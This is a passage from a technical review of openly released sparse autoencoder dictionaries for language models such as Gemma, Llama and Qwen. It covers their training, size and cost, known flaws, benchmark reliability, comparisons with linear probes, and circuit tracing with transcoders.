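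Llama Scope, by He and colleagues, followed three months later, in October 2024, for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It covers the same kinds of sites and adds a transcoder at every layer, a sparse network that imitates what the MLP computes instead of reconstructing its own input. With 32 layers, four sites and two widths, the set has 256 dictionaries. Gemma Scope was trained on Google's own text, but Llama Scope used SlimPajama, a public dataset, so another group could train a comparable SAE on the same source of text.

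Publishing several widths lets researchers study how a dictionary changes as it grows. In Llama Scope's wider dictionary for one middle-layer site, He and colleagues found a latent that responds only to Brexit. The closest match they found in the narrower dictionary responds to historical movements in general. They take this as evidence that wider SAEs learn new features. Lieberum and colleagues are more cautious, noting that latents in a narrow SAE often split into several specialised ones in a wider SAE, and that the sparsity penalty may reward combinations of existing features. One example can't show how often each of these happens.

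### Dictionaries for chat models

Developers first train a base model to continue text and then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Most released SAEs were trained on base models, but many questions that outside researchers ask, such as why a model refuses a request, concern the chat version. The two versions have different weights, so researchers needed to know whether an SAE trained on one would work on the other.

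Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also work on the chat version. They trained a few SAEs on the chat model's activations and compared them with the base model's SAEs on 1,024 of the chat model's own replies. Replacing the chat model's activations with reconstructions made its predictions worse by almost the same amount whichever SAEs they used, although the base SAEs reproduced the activations less closely. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already has, and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next word.

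He and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. Inserting a base SAE's reconstruction at one middle layer raised the base model's prediction loss by 0.162 and the chat model's by only 0.090. They warn that the smaller increase does not mean the SAE fits the chat model better, since errors may raise the loss less on the chat data. However, the SAEs for the final layer's output transferred badly.

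For Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in December 2025, McDougall and colleagues started each chat SAE as a copy of the corresponding base SAE and trained it further on conversations. They took user prompts from two public datasets and had the Gemma models generate the replies. Starting from a copy made training faster and more stable. It also lets researchers compare each chat SAE directly with its base SAE to see what chat training did to the model.

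### Gemma Scope 2 and Matryoshka training

Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Unlike its predecessor, it has the same coverage for the largest model as for the smaller ones. Every layer has SAEs at three sites and a transcoder, in widths of 16K and 256K (K means 1,024). Four selected depths in each model have more widths, up to a million latents for the residual stream. The release also includes networks that span several layers, for tracing computations between them. In the accompanying instructions, McDougall and colleagues recommend that most users start with the four selected depths, a width of 64K or 256K and an L0 of 30 to 60.

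McDougall and colleagues also trained the SAEs differently from those in the first Gemma Scope. They replaced the penalty on the number of active latents (L0) with one that grows as L0 moves away from a chosen target in either direction. They added a second penalty for latents that are active too often, and an aggressive version of it removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

The biggest change is Matryoshka training, which addresses one way that ordinary SAEs can satisfy the sparsity penalty without learning clean concepts. Suppose a model represents both "city" and "Paris". When the text mentions Paris, an accurate dictionary would activate a latent for each. A wide SAE can activate only the Paris latent by building the city direction into it. The city latent then responds to every city except Paris, so a researcher who uses it to detect cities will miss mentions of Paris.

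Matryoshka training puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to do a reasonable job alone. For a list of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < M$, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of successively larger parts of the dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, m_2, \dots, M\}} \Big\lVert x - \Big( b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i \Big) \Big\rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty},$$

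where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. If the first 1,000 latents have no room for one about Paris, the city latent among them must be active on Paris, or the reconstruction from those 1,000 will be poor. General concepts therefore tend to come early in the order, and later latents add detail.

In the release announcement, McDougall and colleagues write that Matryoshka training helps SAEs find more useful concepts and fixes certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. Their technical paper is less definite and lists as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with latent splitting.

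### Qwen-Scope

Alibaba's Qwen team has published the newest of the large sets. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 groups of TopK SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. The SAEs cover the residual stream at every layer, but not the attention or MLP outputs. The team used the base version of six models and only the chat version of Qwen3.5-27B, so researchers cannot compare a model's dictionaries from before and after chat training, as they can with Gemma.

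Two of the models are mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of the many sub-networks in a layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. The team gave these two models an additional, wider dictionary of 128K latents, 64 times the length of the activation, to capture finer detail. The dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, have dictionaries 16 times the activation's length.

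Much of the paper, whose full title ends *Turning Sparse Features into Development Tools for Large Language Models*, is about using the SAEs to improve the models. In one case, a Qwen3 model answered an English question partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by how active they were on the answer and found one for Chinese text near the top. When they suppressed it, the answer stayed in English. They then trained models with a penalty on latents for an unwanted language, which reduced language mixing by more than half in most of their tests, including tests on Gemma and Llama models. The team reports no loss of general ability, although Qwen3-8B's scores on two benchmarks dropped by 2 to 3 points in one setting.

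The team first tried to produce better answers for reinforcement learning by strengthening useful latents, but this could not make the model reason correctly and sometimes made its writing less fluent. It was easier to produce bad answers for the model to learn to avoid. The team did this by strengthening latents linked to endless repetition, and repetition then fell much further than under ordinary training. The same latents were active when a user had asked the model to repeat something, so suppressing them throughout training could have damaged a useful skill.

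### Downloads, licences and a withdrawn API

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained SAEs on Llama 3.3 70B using only internet chat data. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) describes one intermediate layer. To Goodfire's knowledge, this was the most capable openly available model with interpretability tools at the time. At the announcement, Goodfire offered access through an API rather than a download. Users could look up latents and change their values to steer the model. In one demonstration, strengthening a latent made the model describe the Andromeda Galaxy the way a pirate would.

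This arrangement meant researchers didn't have to run a 70-billion-parameter model themselves, but it also let Goodfire decide what they could see. The company removed about 3.5% of the latents, which were either dead or related to harmful content, and asked safety researchers who needed the full set to apply by email. In February 2026, it added a notice that it had deprecated the API and the demonstration interface, so researchers who had built studies on them could no longer count on repeating those studies in the same way.

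People who have downloaded the SAEs can keep using them even if Google takes down the *Gemma Scope* page, which still offers the original set for Gemma 2 alongside the new one. Both Gemma Scope releases have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows any use, including commercial use, as long as users credit the source. The licence covers only the SAEs, and Gemma 2 itself has a separate custom licence.

Qwen-Scope can also be downloaded, but Deng and colleagues set stricter conditions. They prohibit using interpretability tools for non-scientific purposes to interfere with a model's capabilities, or to produce content that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values". Anyone who breaks these terms automatically loses permission to use the set, and the project's owner has the final say on what the terms mean. The terms may restrict research on removing a model's safety training.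 Users can browse some of the latents on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page but cannot yet test them there on their own text.

### How large the sets are

The table compares the main sets. The totals for GPT-2 small, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope were calculated from their published dimensions, and the totals for the two Gemma sets come from Google.

| Set | Models | Sites and layers | Widths | Rule for active latents | Training text | Weights in the set |
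|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 Small SAEs (February 2024) | GPT-2 small | Residual stream, all 12 layers | 24,576 | ReLU | 300 million tokens of web text | 0.45 billion |
| Gemma Scope (July 2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; a little of 27B | Attention, MLP and residual stream, all layers of 2B and 9B | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU | 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE | Hundreds of billions |
| Llama Scope (October 2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Attention, MLP, residual stream and transcoder, all 32 layers | 32K and 128K | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | SlimPajama | 172 billion |
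| Goodfire (2024) | Llama 3.3 70B | One intermediate layer | – | – | Internet chats | – |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | Attention, MLP, residual stream and transcoder, all layers | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU, with Matryoshka training | Text like Gemma 3's training data; conversations for chat models | Over 1 trillion |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream, all layers | 32K to 128K | TopK | Qwen's own training text | 253 billion |

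The size of an SAE depends on the length $n$ of the activation and the number of latents $M$. The encoder and the decoder each have a matrix with $n \times M$ entries, so together they have $2nM$ weights, plus a much smaller number of biases. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries. A 32K dictionary therefore has

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 32{,}768 \approx 0.27 \text{ billion weights},$$

and a 128K dictionary has four times as many, about 1.07 billion. Llama Scope has one of each at 128 places (32 layers with four sites each), so the whole set has $128 \times 1.34 \approx 172$ billion weights. That is more than 20 times the size of the model it describes. At two bytes per weight, the set would take up about 344 gigabytes and the model about 16. Most studies need only a few of the dictionaries, however, and a single 32K one takes up about half a gigabyte.

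Bloom's set for GPT-2 small is also larger than the model, with 453 million weights compared with 124 million. A single SAE can be close to the size of its model. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 entries, so one of its million-latent dictionaries has about 7.5 billion weights.

The formula doesn't include the number of parameters in the language model, so a large mixture-of-experts model can have dictionaries as small as those of a much smaller model. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-1.7B both have activations of 2,048 entries, so a 32K dictionary has 134 million weights for either model. Covering the larger model still takes more compute, both to train dictionaries for 48 layers instead of 28 and to run the model to collect activations.

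### What the large sets cost

Google has given the most detail about the resources its release required, but no monetary figure. Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope used over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the amount as about 15% of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B.

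The project also needed about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of disk space for activations, because an activation takes up far more space than the token it belongs to. Each Gemma 2 9B activation consists of 3,584 four-byte numbers. Storing them for 8 billion tokens at one site takes about 115,000 gigabytes, and the two main models have 204 sites between them. Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations because they trained several SAEs on the same ones, and keeping the files for weeks was at least ten times cheaper than running the language model again.

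Their figures also imply that training one 131,000-latent SAE on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Each training step took 45 milliseconds and processed 4,096 activations. Training an SAE of this width for each of the 126 sites in Gemma 2 9B would take the same eight chips four months, and Google trained several at each site. The disks must also supply more than a gigabyte of activations per second to keep the chips from sitting idle.

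McDougall and colleagues report that Gemma Scope 2 required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. They believe it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. It needed about five times as much storage as the first Gemma Scope.

The computation needed to train an SAE grows faster than its width. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grows roughly as $M^{0.6}$, where $M$ is the width. Doubling the width therefore doubles the number of weights and requires about 1.5 times as many tokens, so training takes about three times the computation. Larger language models also need wider SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error.

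### Smaller sets for narrower purposes

Researchers who need a smaller set than Google published can spend far less. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which its developer describes as self-trained, covers all 64 layers of a Qwen model newer than any in Qwen-Scope. Each layer has one TopK dictionary for the residual stream, with 40,960 latents, half as many as Alibaba's team used for Qwen3.5-27B. Together, the dictionaries have about 27 billion weights, roughly as many as the language model.

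These SAEs took less computation to train mostly because they used less data. Each was trained on 110 million tokens, all related to programming, while most Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 8 billion. The computation needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By that measure, all 64 dictionaries together took about 40% of the computation Google used to train a single 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B, not counting the computation needed to run the language models and collect activations.

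The developer could use so little text because the set has a narrow purpose. It supports a method for generating code faster, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Masking 1,000 latents associated with code reduced acceptance of these guesses by 18.3%, while masking random latents had almost no effect. However, an earlier version of the dictionaries, trained on only 50 million tokens, works better on the model's written reasoning than the final version does, so the extra code seems to have made the SAEs more specialised.

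Using a small model also reduces the resources needed. The *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* covers all 30 layers of a model about the size of GPT-2 small. Each dictionary has 18,432 latents. Together, the dictionaries have about 640 million weights and were trained on about 3.1 billion tokens, fewer than Google used for one of its narrowest SAEs.

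## How far can the released dictionaries be trusted?

Researchers at many institutions rely on the same few sets of dictionaries, so a flaw in one set can affect many studies. If a Gemma Scope latent does not respond to what its label describes, every study that relies on the label will contain the same mistake. Such mistakes are hard to find because nobody has a list of the features that a language model really uses, so researchers cannot check a dictionary against one.

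### Four known flaws

An SAE reconstructs activations only approximately, and a researcher who looks only at its latents cannot see what it leaves out. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). With 160 latents active per token, the SAEs accounted for 85% of the variance in the activations. What an SAE leaves out can matter in practice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that a probe for harmful requests did significantly worse on new kinds of prompts when they trained it on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations.

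The same experiment can give different results depending on the dictionary's width, because latents split into more specific ones in wider dictionaries. A narrow dictionary might have one latent for punctuation where a wide one has separate latents for commas, question marks and closing quotation marks, so switching off a single latent might affect all punctuation in the first but only commas in the second.

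Feature absorption, the flaw behind the city latent that misses Paris, is more troublesome because the latent otherwise looks reliable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a latent for words starting with "s" that fails to activate on "short" because a latent for that word activates instead. Suppose the model represents "starts with s" and "short" by two perpendicular directions of length one, and its activation on "short" is their sum. An SAE with a latent for each direction gives both a value of 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with a value of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$, so the penalty favours the single latent.

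The random seed also affects which latents an SAE learns. One training run might produce a general latent for days of the week, while another produces seven latents, one for each day, and both could reconstruct the activations well. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose whose title states that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. A user with only one dictionary cannot tell which of its latents a second run would also produce.

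Developers have changed the training to reduce some of these problems. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, presented Gated SAEs, an early attempt to avoid side effects of the penalty on latent values. Smith and colleagues found Matryoshka training encouraging because it seemed to reduce absorption substantially, but it may not improve a dictionary in every respect. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from known features and measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. With 20 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs scored lowest, at 0.31, and TopK SAEs highest, at 0.64.

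### What the benchmarks can measure

*SAEBench* (2025) is the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measures how much its scores depend on chance by running each test five times, with different random seeds, on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, which has 65K latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a test's five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about $3.93s$ before the difference is statistically reliable.

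| Test | What it measures | Gemma Scope score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | How accurately a single latent sorts text by attributes such as language or profession | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, one latent | The same ability, on 113 datasets instead of 5 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | How well a written label predicts when a latent is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
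| RAVEL, disentanglement | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about something and leave other facts alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | Whether removing latents for, say, gender corrects a biased profession classifier | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | Whether removing latents for one class harms that class's classifier more than the others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

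On the last test, another SAE would have to score almost twice as high as this one for a single comparison to show that it was better. More seriously, when Chanin removed 500 latents at a time, scores on the last two tests fell as an SAE's training progressed, as if training made the SAE worse. He concludes that nobody should use these two tests to evaluate SAEs.

The other tests can separate very different SAEs but are less reliable for similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants reliably, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several of the others, the best variant was different for each seed. A slightly higher score for a new training method may therefore be due to chance. Each score also summarises many latents, so a high score does not guarantee that the particular latent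 a researcher wants to use is sound.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Even the best SAE may be less useful than a method that needs no dictionary. In several studies before 2025, SAE latents helped researchers remove bias from classifiers, find flaws in a model that predicts human preferences, and stop a model from producing a certain kind of code. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) points out that each study examined a single example, and that the studies varied in how carefully they tested the alternatives.

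In that paper, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary classifiers on many datasets, under difficult conditions where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. Logistic regression on the model's activations did better on average in every condition. SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, so the researchers also tried adding them to a pool of other methods, with no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong enough alternative.

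The change of view was especially clear at Google DeepMind. In April 2024, its interpretability team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. A year later, Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected that a classifier based on a few meaningful latents would not rely on accidental patterns in the training data and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

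They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's safety training, and some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but only asked the model to do a harmless task, such as counting its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

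No single latent could separate the harmful and harmless training prompts. About 20 latents together could, but on the new prompts they did distinctly worse than an ordinary linear probe, which uses every entry of the activation and was nearly perfect even there. Part of the reason was that Google had trained its original chat SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's replies. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had missed a concept of harmful intent that the model uses or whether the model has no single concept of it.

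The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end of some prompts. The team then removed these differences, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because a linear probe trained on the original prompts might have learned them. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could detect such problems about as well as SAEs.

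Smith and colleagues decided to give research on improving SAEs lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They gave more weight to the general lack of clear successes than to their own experiment, and cited other groups' negative results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. They still recommended SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour. This distinction is reasonable because a latent that suggests an explanation is useful even if the researcher needs other methods to test it, whereas a safety monitor has to be right about each prompt.

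Google nevertheless released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 that December. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind acknowledged the change of priority but hoped the set would be useful to other researchers. It expected the newer Gemma 3 models to allow the study of more complex behaviour. Google trained the new chat SAEs in the way Smith and colleagues had recommended. It also penalised overactive latents, which fits their warning that average label scores can hide latents that are often active but hard to interpret.

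### Do trained SAEs beat random ones?

A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that match a given concept by chance. To find out how much this inflates the scores, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions that kept part of the network at or near random values. One version had a random decoder, so its latents had random directions. Another had a random encoder, the part that determines which text activates each latent. In a third, the decoder directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means the same direction).

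The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents across many tokens. Guessing would score 0.5 on classification.

| Version | Variance explained | Classification, one latent | Classification, five latents | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
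| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The table does not quite support the claim by Korznikov and colleagues that the random versions match normal SAEs. The random decoder comes close to normal SAEs on classification with one latent but does much worse on editing. The decoder that stays near its random start does well on editing but does worse than normal SAEs on classification with five latents. Across all the models and layers they tested, normal SAEs did significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on classification with one latent, and 20 of 30 on editing.

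The third version is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can still bring directions much closer to features than chance would. This version scored 0.88 for how well labels predict a latent's activity, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE, but its encoder could still learn which text should activate each latent. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

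The results do show that a score means little without a random baseline. A classification accuracy of 0.72 looks less impressive when a dictionary of random directions reaches 0.69. A separate experiment on artificial data gives stronger evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the underlying features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three, including the JumpReLU type that Google uses, recovered only 7 to 9%, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common.

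None of this directly tests the released dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 500 million tokens each, a sixteenth of what Google used for most of Gemma Scope. They present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, and recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train the random versions too. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so a university group could follow this advice.

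### Latents for reasoning

Ma and colleagues tested released dictionaries more directly by examining a claim many researchers have made, that SAEs contain latents for reasoning. Researchers typically look for these latents by comparing ordinary text with text in which a model or person works through a problem, then picking the latents that respond more strongly to the second kind. But worked solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "let's", so this method would also pick latents for those words.

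The penalty on latent values could bias SAEs towards such words. Suppose activations on reasoning text have two parts of equal overall strength. One part, for the word "wait", has strength 1 in a single direction. The other is spread over 100 directions, because people can express an argument in many ways, so its typical strength in each direction is only 0.1. Even with a perfect dictionary, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$ lowers every latent value by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero. The "wait" latent keeps a value of 0.8, while only about 5 of the other 100 remain active. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result and a similar one for TopK. Gemma Scope 2 uses a different penalty, so the proofs do not cover it exactly, but its penalty also discourages the use of many weak latents at once.

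The main experiments used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for two Gemma 3 chat models and another group's SAE for a reasoning model based on Llama 8B. Further tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B brought the total to 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, the researchers took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They then tested each latent by inserting a few of the words that most strongly activate it into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became noticeably more active, counting small effects. In the main experiments, between 23% and 66% showed a large effect.

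The researchers then examined 248 latents that had not responded to inserted words. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to propose what each latent detects and to write two kinds of counterexample, text that contains no reasoning but should activate the latent and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. Some latents responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "The problem asks". None of the 248 met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning latent, which must respond to reasoning however the text is worded.

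This is strong evidence against the usual way of finding reasoning latents. It is weaker evidence about what SAEs can represent, because the definition is strict and a determined search might also find exceptions for latents with much simpler labels. Running the same search on latents for French or computer code would show how strict the definition is. Ma and colleagues also note that a model could spread its reasoning over many latents, none of which would meet the definition alone.

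They also ran a small steering test, strengthening three of the latents in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Strengthening the latents clearly affected the model's answers but did not make it reason better.

### Checking a latent before relying on it

Like GPT-4's labels for neurons, labels for latents usually describe when they are active, not what they do. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) studies their effects by multiplying each latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, which shows which tokens the latent makes more likely. In SAEs for Gemma 2, only about a quarter of latents favoured a coherent group of tokens, such as different forms of "trust", although the share depends on the threshold used. In 88 to 100% of cases, switching off one of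 these latents in Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B changed the score of the expected token more than switching off a comparable latent did. Some of the remaining latents may influence where the model directs its attention, so they are not necessarily meaningless.

Suppose a researcher finds a released latent labelled "requests for dangerous instructions" and wants to use it to study refusals. She can first test the label by writing dangerous requests that avoid the obvious words and harmless requests that contain them, then counting the latent's mistakes. She should include text that activates the latent weakly, because labels often describe such text poorly. If the latent misses some dangerous requests, she can look for other latents that respond to them, both in the same dictionary and in one of a different width, which may reveal splitting or absorption.

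She also needs to know whether the model uses the latent. She can set it to zero and see whether the model refuses less often, then do the same with an unrelated latent of similar strength, since any large enough change to the activations might affect refusals. She can also replace the activations with the SAE's full reconstruction, leaving every latent alone. If the model then stops refusing, part of what drives its refusals is in the reconstruction error.

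Finally, she can train a linear probe on the same examples. If the probe detects dangerous requests more accurately than the latent does, it is the better choice for a monitor, and she can still use the latent to suggest which kinds of request to investigate. If she wants to claim that the model itself treats such requests as a single concept, she should also check whether an SAE trained with a different seed finds a similar latent.

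## Can outsiders trace a computation from layer to layer?

An SAE can show that a model represents Texas at a certain layer, but not which earlier latents led to that representation or how the model uses it afterwards. To explain the computation, a researcher needs the links between latents at different layers, which together form a circuit. Wang and colleagues found links between attention heads in GPT-2 small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Marks and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to trace circuits between latents, a method known as sparse feature circuits. McDougall and colleagues list extending this method to larger models as an open problem.

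Links between SAE latents are hard to measure because they pass through MLP neurons, which respond nonlinearly. Suppose two latents each add 1 to a neuron's input, and the neuron outputs only the part of its input above 1.5. With both latents active, the output is 0.5. Removing either latent reduces the output to zero, so each appears to produce all of it. An SAE latent typically involves many neurons, and each can cause this problem.

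### Making the links linear

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided the neurons by replacing the MLP with a transcoder. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but its output $\hat{y}$ has to match the MLP's output instead of the input $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}.$$

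Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

Two nonlinear steps remain between one transcoder latent and the next: the normalisation of the residual stream and the attention heads' choice of where to attend. The researcher runs the model on a single prompt, records the normalisation factors and attention weights, and holds them fixed. Everything between two latents is then addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. If latent $s$ has activation $a_s$ and writes in direction $d_s$, and a later latent $t$ reads along direction $e_t$, the contribution of $s$ to $t$ is

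$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, d_s^{\top} J \, e_t,$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the fixed parts of the network carry a vector from $s$ to $t$.

Suppose $s$ has activation 3 and the dot product of $d_s$ and $e_t$ is 0.5. If both latents are at the same token and only the residual stream connects them, $s$ contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the score that determines whether $t$ becomes active. If $s$ is at an earlier token, an attention head must carry its output to $t$'s token. If the attention weight is 0.6 and the head otherwise leaves the vector unchanged, the contribution is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. The contributions to $t$ add up exactly to its score, so the two-latent puzzle does not arise. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same calculation to models that process images as well as text.

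### Latents that span several layers

A model may build up one concept over several layers, and separate dictionaries will then each contain their own version of it. Researchers have developed several networks to deal with this duplication.

| Network | What it reads | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | The activation at one site | The same activation |
| Transcoder | One MLP's input | That MLP's output |
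| Skip transcoder | One MLP's input | That MLP's output, partly through a direct linear map |
| Crosscoder | Activations at several layers | The activations at those layers |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | The MLP inputs at every layer | The MLP outputs at every layer |

A skip transcoder adds a term $W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x$ to its output, which can reproduce the roughly linear part of an MLP's computation without using any latents. In the crosscoders that McDougall and colleagues trained, each latent reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct the activations at that layer and later ones, so the reconstruction of an early layer cannot use information from later layers.

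CLT latents also read from one layer, but they write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic, the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell} \, a^{k},$$

where $a^k$ is the list of latent activations at layer $k$. This makes circuits much shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders (one for each layer, trained separately) produced a chain of seven steps in which every latent stood for Copenhagen. The CLT replaced the chain with latents in the first layer.

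A shorter circuit may also be less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues noticed that Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthened one another in the per-layer version, but the CLT version did not show this. If the model works that way, the CLT misdescribes it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* found a related fault in a toy model whose true computation was known. The CLT turned a computation of several steps into a sum of single steps that gave the same answers. The sparsity penalty can encourage this, because one early latent that writes the results of two steps may incur a smaller penalty than a separate latent for each step. The evidence that this also happens in real language models is preliminary.

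### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues first tested what happens when a CLT replaces every MLP in a small 18-layer model. On prompts that the original model answered correctly but without great confidence, the version with their largest CLT predicted the same next token about half the time. Errors accumulate because errors at one layer affect the next layer's output.

To explain the model's output on a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the CLT missed at each layer and token. With these corrections and fixed attention, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

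The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likeliest next tokens. Its links are the contributions $A_{s \to t}$. With roughly a hundred active latents per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers keep only those that matter most for the output. They take the absolute value of every link and scale the links into each node so that they sum to one. If $P$ is the matrix of scaled links, then

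$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. Suppose the output "Austin" gets 40% of its input from a Texas latent and 60% from a latent that promotes the word "Austin", which in turn gets half of its input from the Texas latent. The Texas latent's influence on the output is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$.

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the links that account for 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 links. They chose these thresholds by hand, and the choice affects the size of the graph. A graph for one prompt about an acronym had 55 nodes at the default setting and 236 when they kept 95% of the influence. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*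 (2025) kept 95% of the influence of links instead of 98%. The researchers then read the text that activates each remaining latent and group similar latents by hand.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

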